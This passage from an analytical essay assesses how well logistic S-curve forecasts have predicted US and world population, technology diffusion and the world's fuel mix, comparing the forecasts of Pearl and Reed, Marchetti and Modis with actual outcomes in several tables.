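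Natural gas and hydropower had nearly stable shares of a growing energy market, so their output rose above the forecast range in 30-year hindcasts with a fixed ceiling. Forecasting their shares instead, or letting the ceiling grow by 2% a year, gave much better results. The 2% came from the long-run growth of world energy use. That rate would have been too high for oil, which grew by about 1.3% a year between 1983 and 2022.

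Forecasts of oil production still had some use despite a large shock, but their accuracy depended on when they were made. Wagenvoort trained the model on data up to 1972, 1979 and 1985, which are before, during and after the shock. The forecasts from 1979 typically became about 20% too high because the model could not predict the drop that followed. Errors in the forecasts from 1985 stayed below 15%, although the later errors were all in the upper part of that range.

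The deviation did make the early forecast for nuclear power inaccurate. The model's median forecast from 1974 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. Growth slowed after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and again after Chernobyl in 1986. By 1984 the slowdown was visible in the data, and a forecast made then was reasonably accurate. The actual value was still inside the 95% range of the 1974 forecast, but that range included both rapid expansion and near-stagnation, so it would have been little help in deciding whether to build reactors.

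Wagenvoort ran hindcasts of wind and solar power from 2010, when solar supplied 0.04% of the world's useful energy, compared with 2.4% in 2024. The hindcasts underestimated solar, by a margin he calls "marginal", but solar generation in 2024 was only just inside the 95% range. The hindcasts overestimated wind capacity, and actual capacity was below the range from 2017 to 2019.

*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) divides growth into phases and measures each one separately instead of fitting a single smooth curve. In its hindcasts, these measures outperformed both year-on-year trends and the parameters of fitted S-curves. It also finds that the fastest growth reached in leading countries gives a reliable upper bound for global expansion, based on national data rather than the world total.

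*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) finds that wind and solar power typically grow fairly steadily within a country for long periods, interrupted by bursts. Its model, PROLONG, projects global growth from the experience of countries that adopted these technologies early. In the central projections, both grow about as fast as in the IPCC's pathways for keeping warming to 2°C.

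Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly ten times the median of the IPCC's scenarios, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. A working-paper version from the same year gives a narrower range of 18 to 290. These forecasts can't be scored yet, but they show how much a forecast depends on the choice between a smooth S-curve and steady growth with bursts.

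### How researchers choose the series

Wagenvoort needed technologies that had finished growing so that he could check whether a forecast was right. He kept only those that had reached at least 80% of their fitted ceiling, and he removed the data from any later decline. This is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it excludes technologies that failed early or never levelled off. A forecaster doesn't know whether a new technology will turn out to be one of these.

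Wagenvoort also removed 34 series partly by judgment. Putting them back gave similar results, so removing them probably didn't determine the ranking. The larger filter is harder to check, because there is no way to score a ceiling forecast for a series that has no ceiling. Wagenvoort acknowledges that forecasts for other technologies could be less accurate because of the selection.

Trials on consumer products can have a similar bias. Siriram (2022), in *Forecasting new product growth*, compared seven curves, including the logistic, Bass, Gompertz, Harvey and exponential, on ten products. The products include iPhones, Facebook, WhatsApp and Netflix, which are among the best-known successes of their time. A method that forecasts them well might also forecast success for products that fail.

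Whether a series looks S-shaped also depends on what the researcher counts. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. They found that technologies do not spread logistically when measured by how intensively people use them. For example, the number of calls per household can keep growing after the share of households with a telephone reaches its limit of 100%.

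Scoring by coverage requires hindsight, because a forecaster doesn't know the true coverage in advance. When Wagenvoort measured the horizon in years instead, Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts made from 5% coverage were typically off by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 for much of the first 30 years. Some horizons were as long as a century, but fewer of the 120 technologies remained in the sample at those lengths, so there is much less evidence about long-range accuracy than the full sample size suggests.

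### Whether knowing the causes helps

Modis expects the logistic to beat curve-fitting because the logistic is based on knowledge of what causes growth. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz asked whether such knowledge helps in practice. He chose population because demographers publish numerical forecasts that a later census can check. In earlier work he had compared 1,000 forecasts with the outcomes and found "ample room for improvement". Knowledge of births, deaths and migration had meanwhile grown rapidly, but he concluded that it had not improved forecasting.

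His examples show how a correct explanation can still be of little use to a forecaster. In many developed countries, birth rates fell from about 1870 to 1935. One explanation was that ambitious parents had fewer children so that they could afford to educate them. To forecast births from this idea, a demographer would need to measure ambition by something other than family size, and then forecast it. Nobody had such data. Assuming that last year's decline would continue worked well until the decline ended.

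Education raises a similar problem. If literacy and lower infant mortality reduce births, a forecaster first has to predict both, which is also difficult. The effect may begin only above some threshold, so its timing is uncertain. Keyfitz notes that demographers could explain why birth rates fall as countries modernize, but could not say when the fall would start or how long it would take.

Similar curves can also have different causes. Births recovered in the 1940s and began to fall again in the 1960s. Keyfitz cites the historian Philippe Ariès, who argued that this second decline had little to do with parents' ambitions for their children and more to do with adults wanting careers and lives of their own. Someone who correctly predicted the new decline by treating it as a return to the old trend might still have misjudged what could stop it.

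The same difficulty applies to a niche that nobody can measure separately from the growth it limits. Causal knowledge could still be useful even if Keyfitz is right. Wagenvoort's results improved when he added evidence of how other technologies had grown, but he used that evidence without settling why technologies grow as they do.

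## Forecasts of population

In 1920, Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen United States censuses from 1790 to 1910 and estimated that the country's population would level off at about 197 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million people.

### The 1920 forecast

Pearl and Reed expected a ceiling because the country's area was limited, and they expected growth to slow as people used up its "still unutilized potentialities of population support". In passages that Shulman reprints, they describe how people in a thinly settled country have large families and encourage immigration, both by urging friends abroad to join them and by attracting strangers with their example. They argue that all of these forces weaken as the country fills up.

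Formulas with no upper limit on population had already produced strange forecasts. The astronomer Henry Pritchett fitted a cubic polynomial to the early censuses, and his formula gives 40.9 billion Americans in the year 3000, according to Pflaumer's *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*. Pearl and Reed thought it presumptuous to predict the population accurately a thousand years ahead, but believed a real law of growth should at least give a rough idea.

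Their curve, in millions of people, was

P = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.0313(t − 1780)))

where t is the calendar year. It passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 and reaches its midpoint in 1914. The coverage was therefore 47%, and at that stage small errors in the data no longer matter much. If the 1910 census had missed 1% of the population, correcting it would have raised the ceiling only to 203 million. By the rule of thumb from Debecker and Modis's simulations, a fit at half coverage should be within 20% of the true ceiling, which would allow for a fitted ceiling of 197 million to be wrong by about 40 or 50 million. The population was already more than 50 million above it by 1990.

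### The record against the census

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the logistic curve with the three censuses since 1910. The curve was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They thought the last error was about as large as the probable error in the census. The curve looks worse as a forecast of growth, because it predicted an increase of 13.9 million during the 1930s and the actual increase was 8.6 million.

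Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of conditions occurred, and they had promised to fit a new logistic if one did. In 1940 they couldn't tell whether the gap between the census and their curve was a minor fluctuation or the start of a new trend, and they expected the 1950 census to settle the question. Partly as a token of good faith, they fitted a second curve to all the censuses from 1790 to 1940, which gave a lower ceiling of 184 million.

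| Census | Count (millions) | 1920 curve | Error | 1940 curve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | +1.6% | – | – |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | −0.3% | – | – |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | +3.7% | – | – |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | −1.8% | 143.8 | −5.0% |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | −11.2% | 153.0 | −14.7% |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | −17.4% | 160.4 | −21.1% |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | −22.8% | 166.3 | −26.6% |
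| 1990 | 248.7 | 180.4 | −27.5% | 170.8 | −31.3% |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | −34.4% | 174.3 | −38.1% |
| 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 | −42.6% | 178.8 | −46.1% |

The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

The revision made every later forecast worse. The 1940 deviation closed, as Marchetti and Modis would expect, and by 1950 the count was slightly above the old curve. But the population then passed Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197 million in the mid-1960s and was 68% above that ceiling by 2020.

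### Births and immigration

The baby boom caused most of the early errors in logistic forecasts of population. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the usual explanation that the boom came from soldiers returning from World War II and starting families. He fitted a declining logistic curve to American births in 1909–1933 and 1973–2006, and found that births were above it from 1934 to 1972. The war shows up only as a small wiggle in the 1940s.

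The extra births on Modis's curve add up to about 250 per thousand inhabitants, or roughly 40 million people. (He puts the boom at 234.6 million births, apparently because he read a sum of yearly rates as millions.) Pearl and Reed's forecast for 1970 was 35 million too low. The comparison is rough, since their curve implies a different trend in births from his, but the boom was big enough to account for most of the error.

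The birth rate returned to its old trend within forty years, but the deviation in population was permanent because the extra people were still there and had children of their own. Modis could separate the boom from the trend only because he knew how the birth rate changed after 1973.

Demographers using much more detailed methods also missed the boom. Pflaumer reports that Thompson and Whelpton, two respected demographers, underestimated yearly growth by about one percentage point in their 1943 forecasts. A logistic curve that Pflaumer fitted to the censuses up to 1940 underestimated it by about 0.7 points on average.

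Immigration is the other common explanation. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the later growth of the United States to its being an open system, unlike the world as a whole. But the country was just as open during the period Pearl and Reed's data covered. *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920* counts over 33 million recorded arrivals in that period, and in the two decades before the First World War about a third of the country's growth came from net migration. Pearl and Reed mistakenly assumed that immigration would fade as the country filled up. Instead, it depended on Congress, which cut immigration sharply in the 1920s and eased the restrictions in 1965.

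The timing also limits how much immigration can explain. Only about 6 million immigrants arrived in the 1950s and 1960s, when the population grew by 52 million and exceeded the ceiling. Immigration explains much more of the widening gap since then.

### The world's ceilings

Migration doesn't change the world's total population, so the world is a fairer test of a theory about closed populations. In the 1920s Pearl estimated a world ceiling of about 2 billion, which the population passed by 1930, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015). He raised the ceiling to about 2.6 billion in 1936. The next table compares both ceilings with world populations of 6.1 billion in 2000 and 8.06 billion in 2023. A logistic curve never exceeds its ceiling, so the differences are the smallest possible errors in his forecasts for those years.

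| Pearl's ceiling | Population passed it | Error in 2000 | Error in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 billion | by 1930 | at least −67% | at least −75% |
| 2.6 billion | early 1950s | at least −57% | at least −68% |

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls as population rises. The world's rate rose with its population until about 1966, so applying Yule's 1925 test could have revealed that a logistic did not fit. The trend line in *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* implies growth of about 1.2% a year at 2 billion people and 2.2% at 3.3 billion.

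### The curve, the ceiling or the border

Treating an open country as closed can't be the whole problem, because the world forecasts also failed and the world is closed. The ceiling also depended heavily on the choice of curve. When Pflaumer fitted a Gompertz curve to the thirteen censuses that Pearl and Reed had used, its ceiling was about 1.9 billion, almost ten times theirs. The Gompertz forecast was no better, however, because from 1910 it overestimated growth by about as much as the logistic underestimated it.

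Verhulst had run into the same difficulty with Belgium's population. According to Nautilus, his logistic curve gave a ceiling of 6.6 million, and a second formula, in which growth slowed more gradually, gave 9.4 million. Both fit the past data, but Belgium now has more than 11 million people, which exceeds both ceilings.

Pflaumer also ran a long series of hindcasts. He fitted several curves to the American censuses from 1790 up to each of twelve dates between 1890 and 2000, then compared the forecast growth rates with what happened. The logistic was too low on average from every one of the twelve dates. These are the typical errors, in percentage points of growth per year:

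| Forecast horizon | Logistic | Gompertz | Parabola | Last decade's growth rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 50 years | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 years | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Underestimating annual growth by 0.51 percentage points makes a forecast about 23% too low after 50 years. At 50 years, the logistic curve was no more accurate than a forecast that assumed the latest growth rate would last forever. Its ceiling made it more accurate only at 70 years and beyond.

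The parabola did best in Pflaumer's hindcasts, which counts against the idea that a law of growth should beat curve-fitting. James Stevens, a physics professor in Maine, published one in 1900, using only the censuses up to 1880 and no theory of population. His forecast for the year 2000 was 287.8 million, 2% too high. Pearl and Reed had a theory and three more censuses, and their forecast was 34% too low. Pflaumer warns against generalizing from this. His twelve hindcasts overlap and all come from one country's history, so they amount to far fewer than twelve independent tests. A parabola that keeps rising will also give absurd forecasts eventually, as Stevens's does when it reaches 10 billion by the year 3000.

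The mathematician Joel Cohen objected that forecasters like Pearl treated the population ceiling as fixed, although people also invent things that make room for more people. The United States had 92 million people in 1910 and, on Pearl and Reed's curve, room for 105 million more. If each additional person creates room for c others, that person uses up only 1 − c of a place, so the population can grow by 105/(1 − c) million before the room runs out. If c is one half, growth stops at 302 million instead of 197 million.

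But this helps explain the failure only if c changed. If each additional person had always created room for half another, the remaining room would have shrunk linearly as the population grew. Growth would still have been logistic, and the early censuses would already have pointed to the higher ceiling. Invention therefore undermines a logistic forecast only when its pace changes, and a forecaster would have to anticipate that change.

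I think Pearl and Reed's deeper mistake was to treat the ceiling as the number of people the country could support. They never measured how many it could feed or house. They got their figure of 197 million by extrapolating the slowdown in growth before 1910. That slowdown had a lot to do with family size, which people can change even when nothing is scarce. When Americans started having more children, there was no shortage to push the population back towards the curve.

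### Adding a new curve

Pearl and Reed's own repair was to let a population move to a new logistic with a higher ceiling. Yule suggested in 1925 that this might happen when a farming country industrializes, or that a country might contain two populations on separate curves. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, developed the idea by adding logistic curves together. Each technological revolution raises the limit, and a new curve starts from the old one's ceiling, or partway up if the invention comes early:

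S(t) = M1 / (1 + exp(−a1(t − t1))) + M2 / (1 + exp(−a2(t − t2)))

For England, the first curve levels off at 5 million and the second, centred on 1892, adds 48 million. Japan's population first levels off at 33 million, and a second curve, centred on 1950, adds 103 million. Marchetti and colleagues connect this second rise with Japan's adoption of Western technology after the 1860s.

Both fits look good, but England's has since proved too low and Japan's too high. In 2021 England's curve stood at about 51.5 million, with a combined ceiling of 53 million, but the census counted 56.5 million. Immigration contributed a lot to the gap. Japan's curve was still close in 2010, at 130 million against an actual 128 million. By 2025 the population had fallen to about 123 million, but the curve had risen to 133 million because a sum of rising logistics can't go down.

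For the United States, Marchetti and colleagues used a sum of four logistic curves, timed to long economic cycles. Each curve has three adjustable parameters, so they fitted twelve parameters to only about twenty censuses. They admit that other combinations fit equally well and that the method "does not say what will come next". They then drew a larger logistic through the midpoints of the four, which levels off at about 390 million around 2100, an exercise they call "acrobatic". They put its midpoint at around 1940, when an ordinary logistic with that ceiling would have reached 195 million, but the country had only 132 million people.

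Forecasting from births and deaths had mixed results. For Norway, the logistic curve for female life expectancy had a limit of 84 years, and Norwegian women now live slightly longer. For Finland, one logistic curve described the fall from about five children per woman to about one and a half, and a second described the baby boom on top of it. Neither curve could show whether another boom or fall was coming.

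### Seeing the next step in time

These histories give no rule for predicting the next step. The second step raised the limit about tenfold in England and fourfold in Japan, and the steps came 352 and 413 years apart. To predict another, a forecaster would have to predict an invention, how many people it could support, and whether people would have enough children to reach that number.

Even spotting a new step soon after it starts is hard, as the American censuses show. The 1940 count was well below the curve, so Pearl and his colleagues lowered the ceiling, just as births were rising. The 1950 count was 1.8% above the old curve, but this gap was smaller than the 1940 one, which had turned out to mean little. The break became obvious only with the 1960 census, when the population was a few years from passing the ceiling. Repeated epidemic waves present the same problem on a much shorter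 timescale.

Even after spotting the step, the forecaster has data only from its early part, so the step's ceiling is hard to estimate. Pflaumer's Gompertz fits give some idea of how much an estimate can move. The ceiling was 411 million with censuses up to 1950, 829 million with those up to 1970, and 1.37 billion with those up to 2010. An ordinary logistic fitted to censuses up to 2010 gave 485 million.

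That last curve has done well so far. It predicted growth of 23.0 million between 2010 and 2020, close to the actual growth of about 22.4 million, while the parabola and the Gompertz both predicted more than 28 million. Pflaumer had ruled out the logistic as a forecasting model because he expected it to be too low. One good decade doesn't prove him wrong, since Pearl and Reed's logistic forecast was also very accurate for 1930 but later failed.

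### The slowdown in world growth

World population has followed a logistic curve only since about 1966. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* finds that the growth rate has fallen almost in a straight line as the population has risen. Extending that line to zero growth gives a ceiling of about 12.4 billion people.

A direct calculation suggests that the logistic equation reproduces the actual population with these numbers, although the paper reports that it doesn't. Starting from 3.4 billion in 1966, the equation gives 4.45 billion in 1980, 5.7 billion in 1995 and 8.1 billion in 2023, all very close to the real figures. This close fit doesn't establish the ceiling, because the paper also describes the same decline in growth with an exponential curve, on which the population never stops rising.

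Modis fitted a logistic to world population since 1950 and got 9.0 billion for 2040. He compares this with the US Census Bureau's 9.17 billion, and the United Nations' 2024 projection is also about 9.2 billion. These agree well, but 2040 is too early to test the curve's ceiling. His curve grows fastest in 1997, when the world had about 5.9 billion people, so it should level off at nearly 12 billion. It would still be rising in 2100, at about 11 billion, whereas the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

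The UN's projections aren't a fixed standard either. In 2015 the UN expected 11.2 billion people by 2100, about a billion more than it does now. Marchetti and colleagues point out that in 1951 its highest estimate for 1980 was 3.6 billion, far below the actual population of 4.45 billion.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, expects a much earlier peak. He finds that from 1700 to 2000 the population followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had noticed this pattern in 1960 and jokingly set doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko smooths the hyperbola so that it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

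This forecast is probably wrong already. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by roughly 70 million a year, which would take it past 8.23 billion by 2026. Yakovenko's formula fits three centuries of data closely and matches the 2023 population quite well, but its growth slows much too quickly after that.

Yakovenko may still be right that the population will peak and fall, as Japan's already has. The UN expects the same for the world because women are having fewer children, but a logistic curve can't represent that decline. Pearl's ceilings were too low because birth rates didn't keep falling as he expected. If birth rates now stay below the level needed to replace each generation, a ceiling of 12 billion will be too high.

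## Forecasts of the world's energy mix

Pearl's population forecasts failed because the population outgrew the ceiling of his curves. A fuel's share of the energy market can't exceed 100%, so forecasting shares avoids much of that problem. World statistics on fuel use also go back to 1860. Energy was therefore a promising subject for logistic curves, and in the 1970s Marchetti used them to forecast which fuels the world would burn in 2000 and beyond.

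*Primary Energy Substitution Models* (Marchetti, 1975; published as a journal article in 1977) starts from what Marchetti called an iconoclastic hypothesis, that fuels compete for a market in the same way as brands of soap. He built on the Fisher-Pry model, which describes one product replacing another, but he needed an extra rule because three or four fuels usually shared the energy market. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, his colleague at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, wrote a computer program to apply it and documented the program in *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979).

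### How the model handles several fuels

*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) divides the life of each fuel into growth, saturation and decline. During growth and decline, a fuel follows a straight Fisher-Pry line, so the ratio of its share to the rest of the market changes at a constant percentage rate. Only one fuel saturates at a time, the oldest of those still growing, and its share is whatever the other fuels leave.

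Suppose coal has 50% of a market, oil 40% and gas 10%. Each decade, the ratio of coal's share to the combined share of the other two fuels halves, while the same ratio for gas doubles. Oil gets the remaining share.

| Decade | Coal | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 48.5% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 41.8% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 30.1% | 64.0% |

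Oil rises, peaks and falls, although nobody has fitted a curve to its peak. As it declines, its path on the logarithmic plot straightens. The program finds the moment when the curvature is smallest relative to the slope and extends the path from there as a straight line. It then assigns the remainder to gas.

Under these rules, a fuel that has begun to decline can never recover. A new fuel takes market share from the saturating fuel and doesn't affect the declining ones. The model also can't predict when a new fuel will appear, so the forecaster has to add one by hand.

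### A century of straight lines

Marchetti and Nakicenovic needed only two numbers per fuel to describe more than a hundred years of market shares. They found that a fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and that coal, oil and gas had grown at almost the same rate. These trends continued through two world wars, a depression and large swings in prices, and they wrote that the system behaved as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Scarcity didn't seem to drive the changes, since wood was still plentiful when coal displaced it, and so was coal when oil displaced it.

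Their hindcasts were better evidence than the fit. Marchetti used oil's share of the American market in the 1930s to forecast its share up to 1970, and was accurate to within 1%. For the world, he and Nakicenovic used only data from 1900 to 1920 to forecast the next fifty years. The forecasts stayed close to the data, except that natural gas was off by about 7 percentage points at the end. This was a large error for gas, which had somewhat less than a fifth of the market in 1970, though they thought it small for a forecast that spanned a depression and a world war.

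They also reported good fits in about 300 cases. Many of these cases overlapped, such as the world with wood and the world without it, so there were far fewer independent successes. Anyone running a hindcast also knows which new fuels appeared, whereas a forecaster in 1920 could not have been sure that no new fuel would matter before 1970.

### The forecasts for 2000

*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2007) compared Marchetti's forecasts for 2000 with the actual shares. The last column below adds estimates for 2025, based on the accounting definition that was standard until recently.

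| Fuel | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, 2000 | Estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% | 23% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% | 31% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% | 26% |

Marchetti forecast that gas would dominate the world energy market by the end of the twentieth century. Its share in 2000 was 27 points lower than he predicted, and oil and coal together kept those 27 points. For oil, assuming no change from 1973 would have been more accurate. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts oil's share at 46% in 1973, 9 points from its share in 2000, whereas Marchetti's forecast was off by 12 points.

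Marchetti and Nakicenovic considered nuclear power the weakest part of their forecast, because it had only just reached 1% of the market and they had to guess its growth rate. They assumed a 6% share in 2000, with 10% as a more optimistic alternative. The lower figure was about right. The other fuels in the table leave 13% of the market, and hydropower accounted for about 6 percentage points of it, so nuclear power had at most about 7%. After 2000, nuclear power also fell below its forecast curve. A logistic curve through 1% in the early 1970s and 6% in 2000 reaches roughly a quarter of the market by 2025, but the actual share was about 4%.

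Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected solar energy, geothermal energy and fusion to play a negligible role for the next fifty years because new sources take so long to spread. Marchetti had concluded in 1975 that the choice was to "go nuclear or bust". Yet solar panels contributed more to the growth of the world's energy supply in 2025 than any other source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Solar's share that year was about 4% on the old definition. In the model, going from 1% to 4% takes about thirty years at the usual pace. Marchetti and Nakicenovic allowed for a faster start, since new technologies often grow quickly on outside investment until they have 2% or 3% of the market. They expected growth to slow after that, but solar generation still grew by 30% in 2025.

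Forecasts for single countries could be more extreme. In West Germany, a new fuel seemed to need only about 25 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. The curves implied that oil would virtually disappear there by 2000, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic suggested that cars could run on hydrogen or methanol instead. But oil was still Germany's largest source of energy in 2000.

They called their projections exploratory and warned that the one for nuclear power relied on a guess. But the largest errors were for coal and gas, which had followed their lines for decades.

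### What broke the pattern

Researchers date the break differently. Devezas and colleagues describe shares that became nearly flat from the mid-1980s, while Modis sees coal and gas leaving their fitted lines as early as the mid-1960s. The data that Marchetti and Nakicenovic used ran past that earlier date, yet they described the fit as apparently perfect. A small departure is hard to see on a graph that covers a century, even if it later becomes large.

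The dates matter because they suggest different causes. H. B. Stewart noticed the flattening by 1989, according to Modis. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. In a passage quoted by Devezas and colleagues, Smil writes that after 1973 "many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale", and that stable shares replaced substitution. His examples include the return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's growing efficiency. If the deviations began in the mid-1960s, the 1973 oil crisis can't have started them, though it could have made them much larger.

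Smil concluded that forecasters should "abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts", such as a figure for total energy demand in twenty years, according to a book review in Issues in Science and Technology's *Energy Futures*.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic considered the oil crisis and doubted that it would change the rates of substitution, because earlier price changes hadn't. The Energy Institute concludes that the shocks of the 1970s permanently changed the path of oil demand. Oil use grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year from then until 1979. It then fell, and took ten years to return to its 1979 level. Modis checked four fuels against a 1987 version of the graph, drawn after both shocks, and found that only oil stayed near its line. The model already had oil's share falling, so a crisis that cut oil use would have helped the data follow the line.

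Coal's recovery shows another weakness of the method. Each fuel's share of world energy depends on which countries are growing as well as on which fuels people prefer. Suppose one country uses 100 units of energy, 10% of it from coal, and another uses 20 units, 70% of it from coal. Coal supplies 20% of the total. If the second country grows to 100 units, coal's share doubles to 40%, although neither country has switched fuels.

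Something similar happened as China industrialized. Ember's 2026 summary of the *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy*, which the think tank helped to write, finds that coal became the main source of growth in the world's energy supply between 1996 and 2005. Even if gas had kept a constant advantage over coal in every country, as the Fisher-Pry model assumes, gas could still have lost share to coal worldwide. In Marchetti's model, coal was already in decline, so no choice of growth rates could have produced this recovery.

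### Waiting for the deviations to close

Modis reports that defenders of the model generally dismissed the deviations as "to be soon reabsorbed", expecting the data to return to the lines. IIASA researchers kept the model unchanged as late as 2002. Devezas and colleagues found it strange that these forecasts didn't discuss the deviations. Nakicenovic's 2002 graph had data only up to the early 1990s.

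Waiting for the deviations to close was reasonable at first, since many earlier disturbances had faded. But the expectation that they will close can be proven wrong only if it has a time limit. Coal was 15 percentage points above its forecast in 2000, and by 2025 its share had barely changed. By then the deviations had lasted about sixty years, more than half the time a fuel was supposed to take to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. *Technology substitution in the energy market* likewise found that data from individual countries had scattered more widely around the model in recent decades.

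Modis eventually gave up Marchetti's version of the model but still believed in logistic substitution. So did Devezas and his colleagues, who called the flat shares "probably a transitory phenomenon". They all suspected that Marchetti had chosen the wrong competitors.

### Regrouping the fuels

Devezas and his colleagues combine oil and gas into one competitor. The two fuels have similar geological origins, often come from the same companies, and travel through pipes. With this grouping, wood, coal and fluid fuels replace one another at regular intervals, but only until the mid-1970s.

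To continue the pattern after that, they add energy efficiency as a competitor, measured by the world's economic output per unit of energy relative to 1960. If output per unit has risen by a factor of 1.5 and a fossil fuel supplies 45% of the energy, they divide 45% by 1.5, which gives the fuel 30% and efficiency the other 15%.

The calculation itself creates much of the substitution it is meant to measure, although it is reasonable to treat insulation or a better engine as an alternative to burning fuel. Suppose fossil fuels keep a constant 85% of the market while output per unit of energy doubles. The method halves their share to 42.5% and assigns the other 42.5% to efficiency, even though no fuel has replaced another. Any constant share declines in this way when it is divided by steadily growing output per unit of energy. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of 1960 as the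 starting year, and Modis objects that economic output is an unreliable monetary measure.

In a separate statistical extrapolation by Devezas and his colleagues, correcting for efficiency also brings forward the date when nuclear power and renewables reach 60% of the mix, from 2100 to about 2040.

In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, first published in 2019, Modis groups the fuels differently. He pairs coal with oil, pairs natural gas with hydropower, and treats nuclear power and renewables as separate competitors. He also starts in 1965 instead of 1860, because a single source, the *Statistical Review* then published by BP, covers the whole period consistently. Starting in 1965 also excludes the century of data that had made the model famous and leaves only the period in which it failed.

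Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, updates the forecasts with data to 2020. Coal and oil are still together, but gas and hydropower are now separate. In 2019 he had defended pairing them on the grounds that both were cleaner and gaining ground. The update doesn't explain why he separated them. These are the two sets of forecasts for 2050:

| Source | 2019 paper | Update |
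|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 56% | 30% |
| Natural gas and hydropower | 38% | 38% |
| Nuclear power | 1% | 4% |
| Renewables other than hydropower | 5.4% | 28% |

Modis argues that oil belongs with coal because both are heavy polluters and the world is becoming more concerned about pollution. He gives less weight to the geology and pipelines that oil shares with gas. Both arguments sound plausible, but they lead to incompatible groupings, and each side chose its grouping after seeing which shares had deviated from their lines. Concern about pollution also doesn't explain why coal was the main source of growth around 2000.

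Coal and oil together form a straight line for a simpler reason. Modis chose them partly because their shares moved in opposite directions, and such movements cancel when the shares are added. The straight line is then a result of the selection and gives little evidence that coal and oil behave as one species.

A forecaster who regroups energy sources has many choices. Six sources can be sorted into groups in 203 ways, and the forecaster can also choose the first year of data, the years used to set the slope of each line, and the source that gets the remainder. Modis assigned the remainder to nuclear power in 2019 and to renewables in the update. He used the years 2012 to 2020 to set the line for coal and oil together, and the last fourteen years to set the lines that separate coal from oil. With this many choices, some combination will probably give straight lines even if the shares follow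 no law. Testing whether they follow one therefore requires forecasts made with a fixed grouping.

### Two fits to total energy use

Modis's forecasts for each fuel also depend on his logistic curve for total energy use, and the position of that curve differs considerably between the two papers.

| | Data to 2017 | Data to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with 90% range | 1997 ± 3 years | 2005 ± 6 years |
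| Coverage | 70% | 62% |
| Ceiling implied by the forecasts | about 800 EJ | about 950 EJ |
| Forecast for 2050 | 720 EJ | 773 EJ |

An exajoule (EJ) is the energy in about 24 million tonnes of oil. Adding three years of data moved the midpoint eight years later and raised the ceiling by almost a fifth, which lowered coverage. Each fit's midpoint lies outside the other fit's 90% range. The two fits share nearly all their data and should agree much more closely than two independent estimates would, so at least one of the ranges was too narrow.

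Modis notes that the statisticians had since restated the data in exajoules, which led to significantly different results. A change of units alone can't explain the difference, because multiplying every value by the same number scales the ceiling in proportion but leaves the midpoint and the coverage unchanged. The restatement must have changed some years more than others, or the new data or his choice of weights must have moved the curve. The papers don't give enough detail to separate these causes. The ceiling did move in the direction expected from the low-ceiling bias.

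The error ranges are also hard to reconcile. The uncertainty in the midpoint doubled, yet the range around the 2025 forecast narrowed from +3.2% and −4.6% in the first paper to +1.8% and −2.9% in the update. However, the update was three years closer to 2025.

### Matching the definitions

Modis's forecasts cannot be compared directly with the latest *Statistical Review*, because the Energy Institute, which now publishes it, changed its accounting in 2025. Until then, the Review counted electricity from wind, solar and hydropower as the amount of fossil fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. The new figures count only the electricity. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, explain that the old method made these sources look about 2.5 times as large. Modis used the 2018 and 2021 editions, so his forecasts follow the old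 method.

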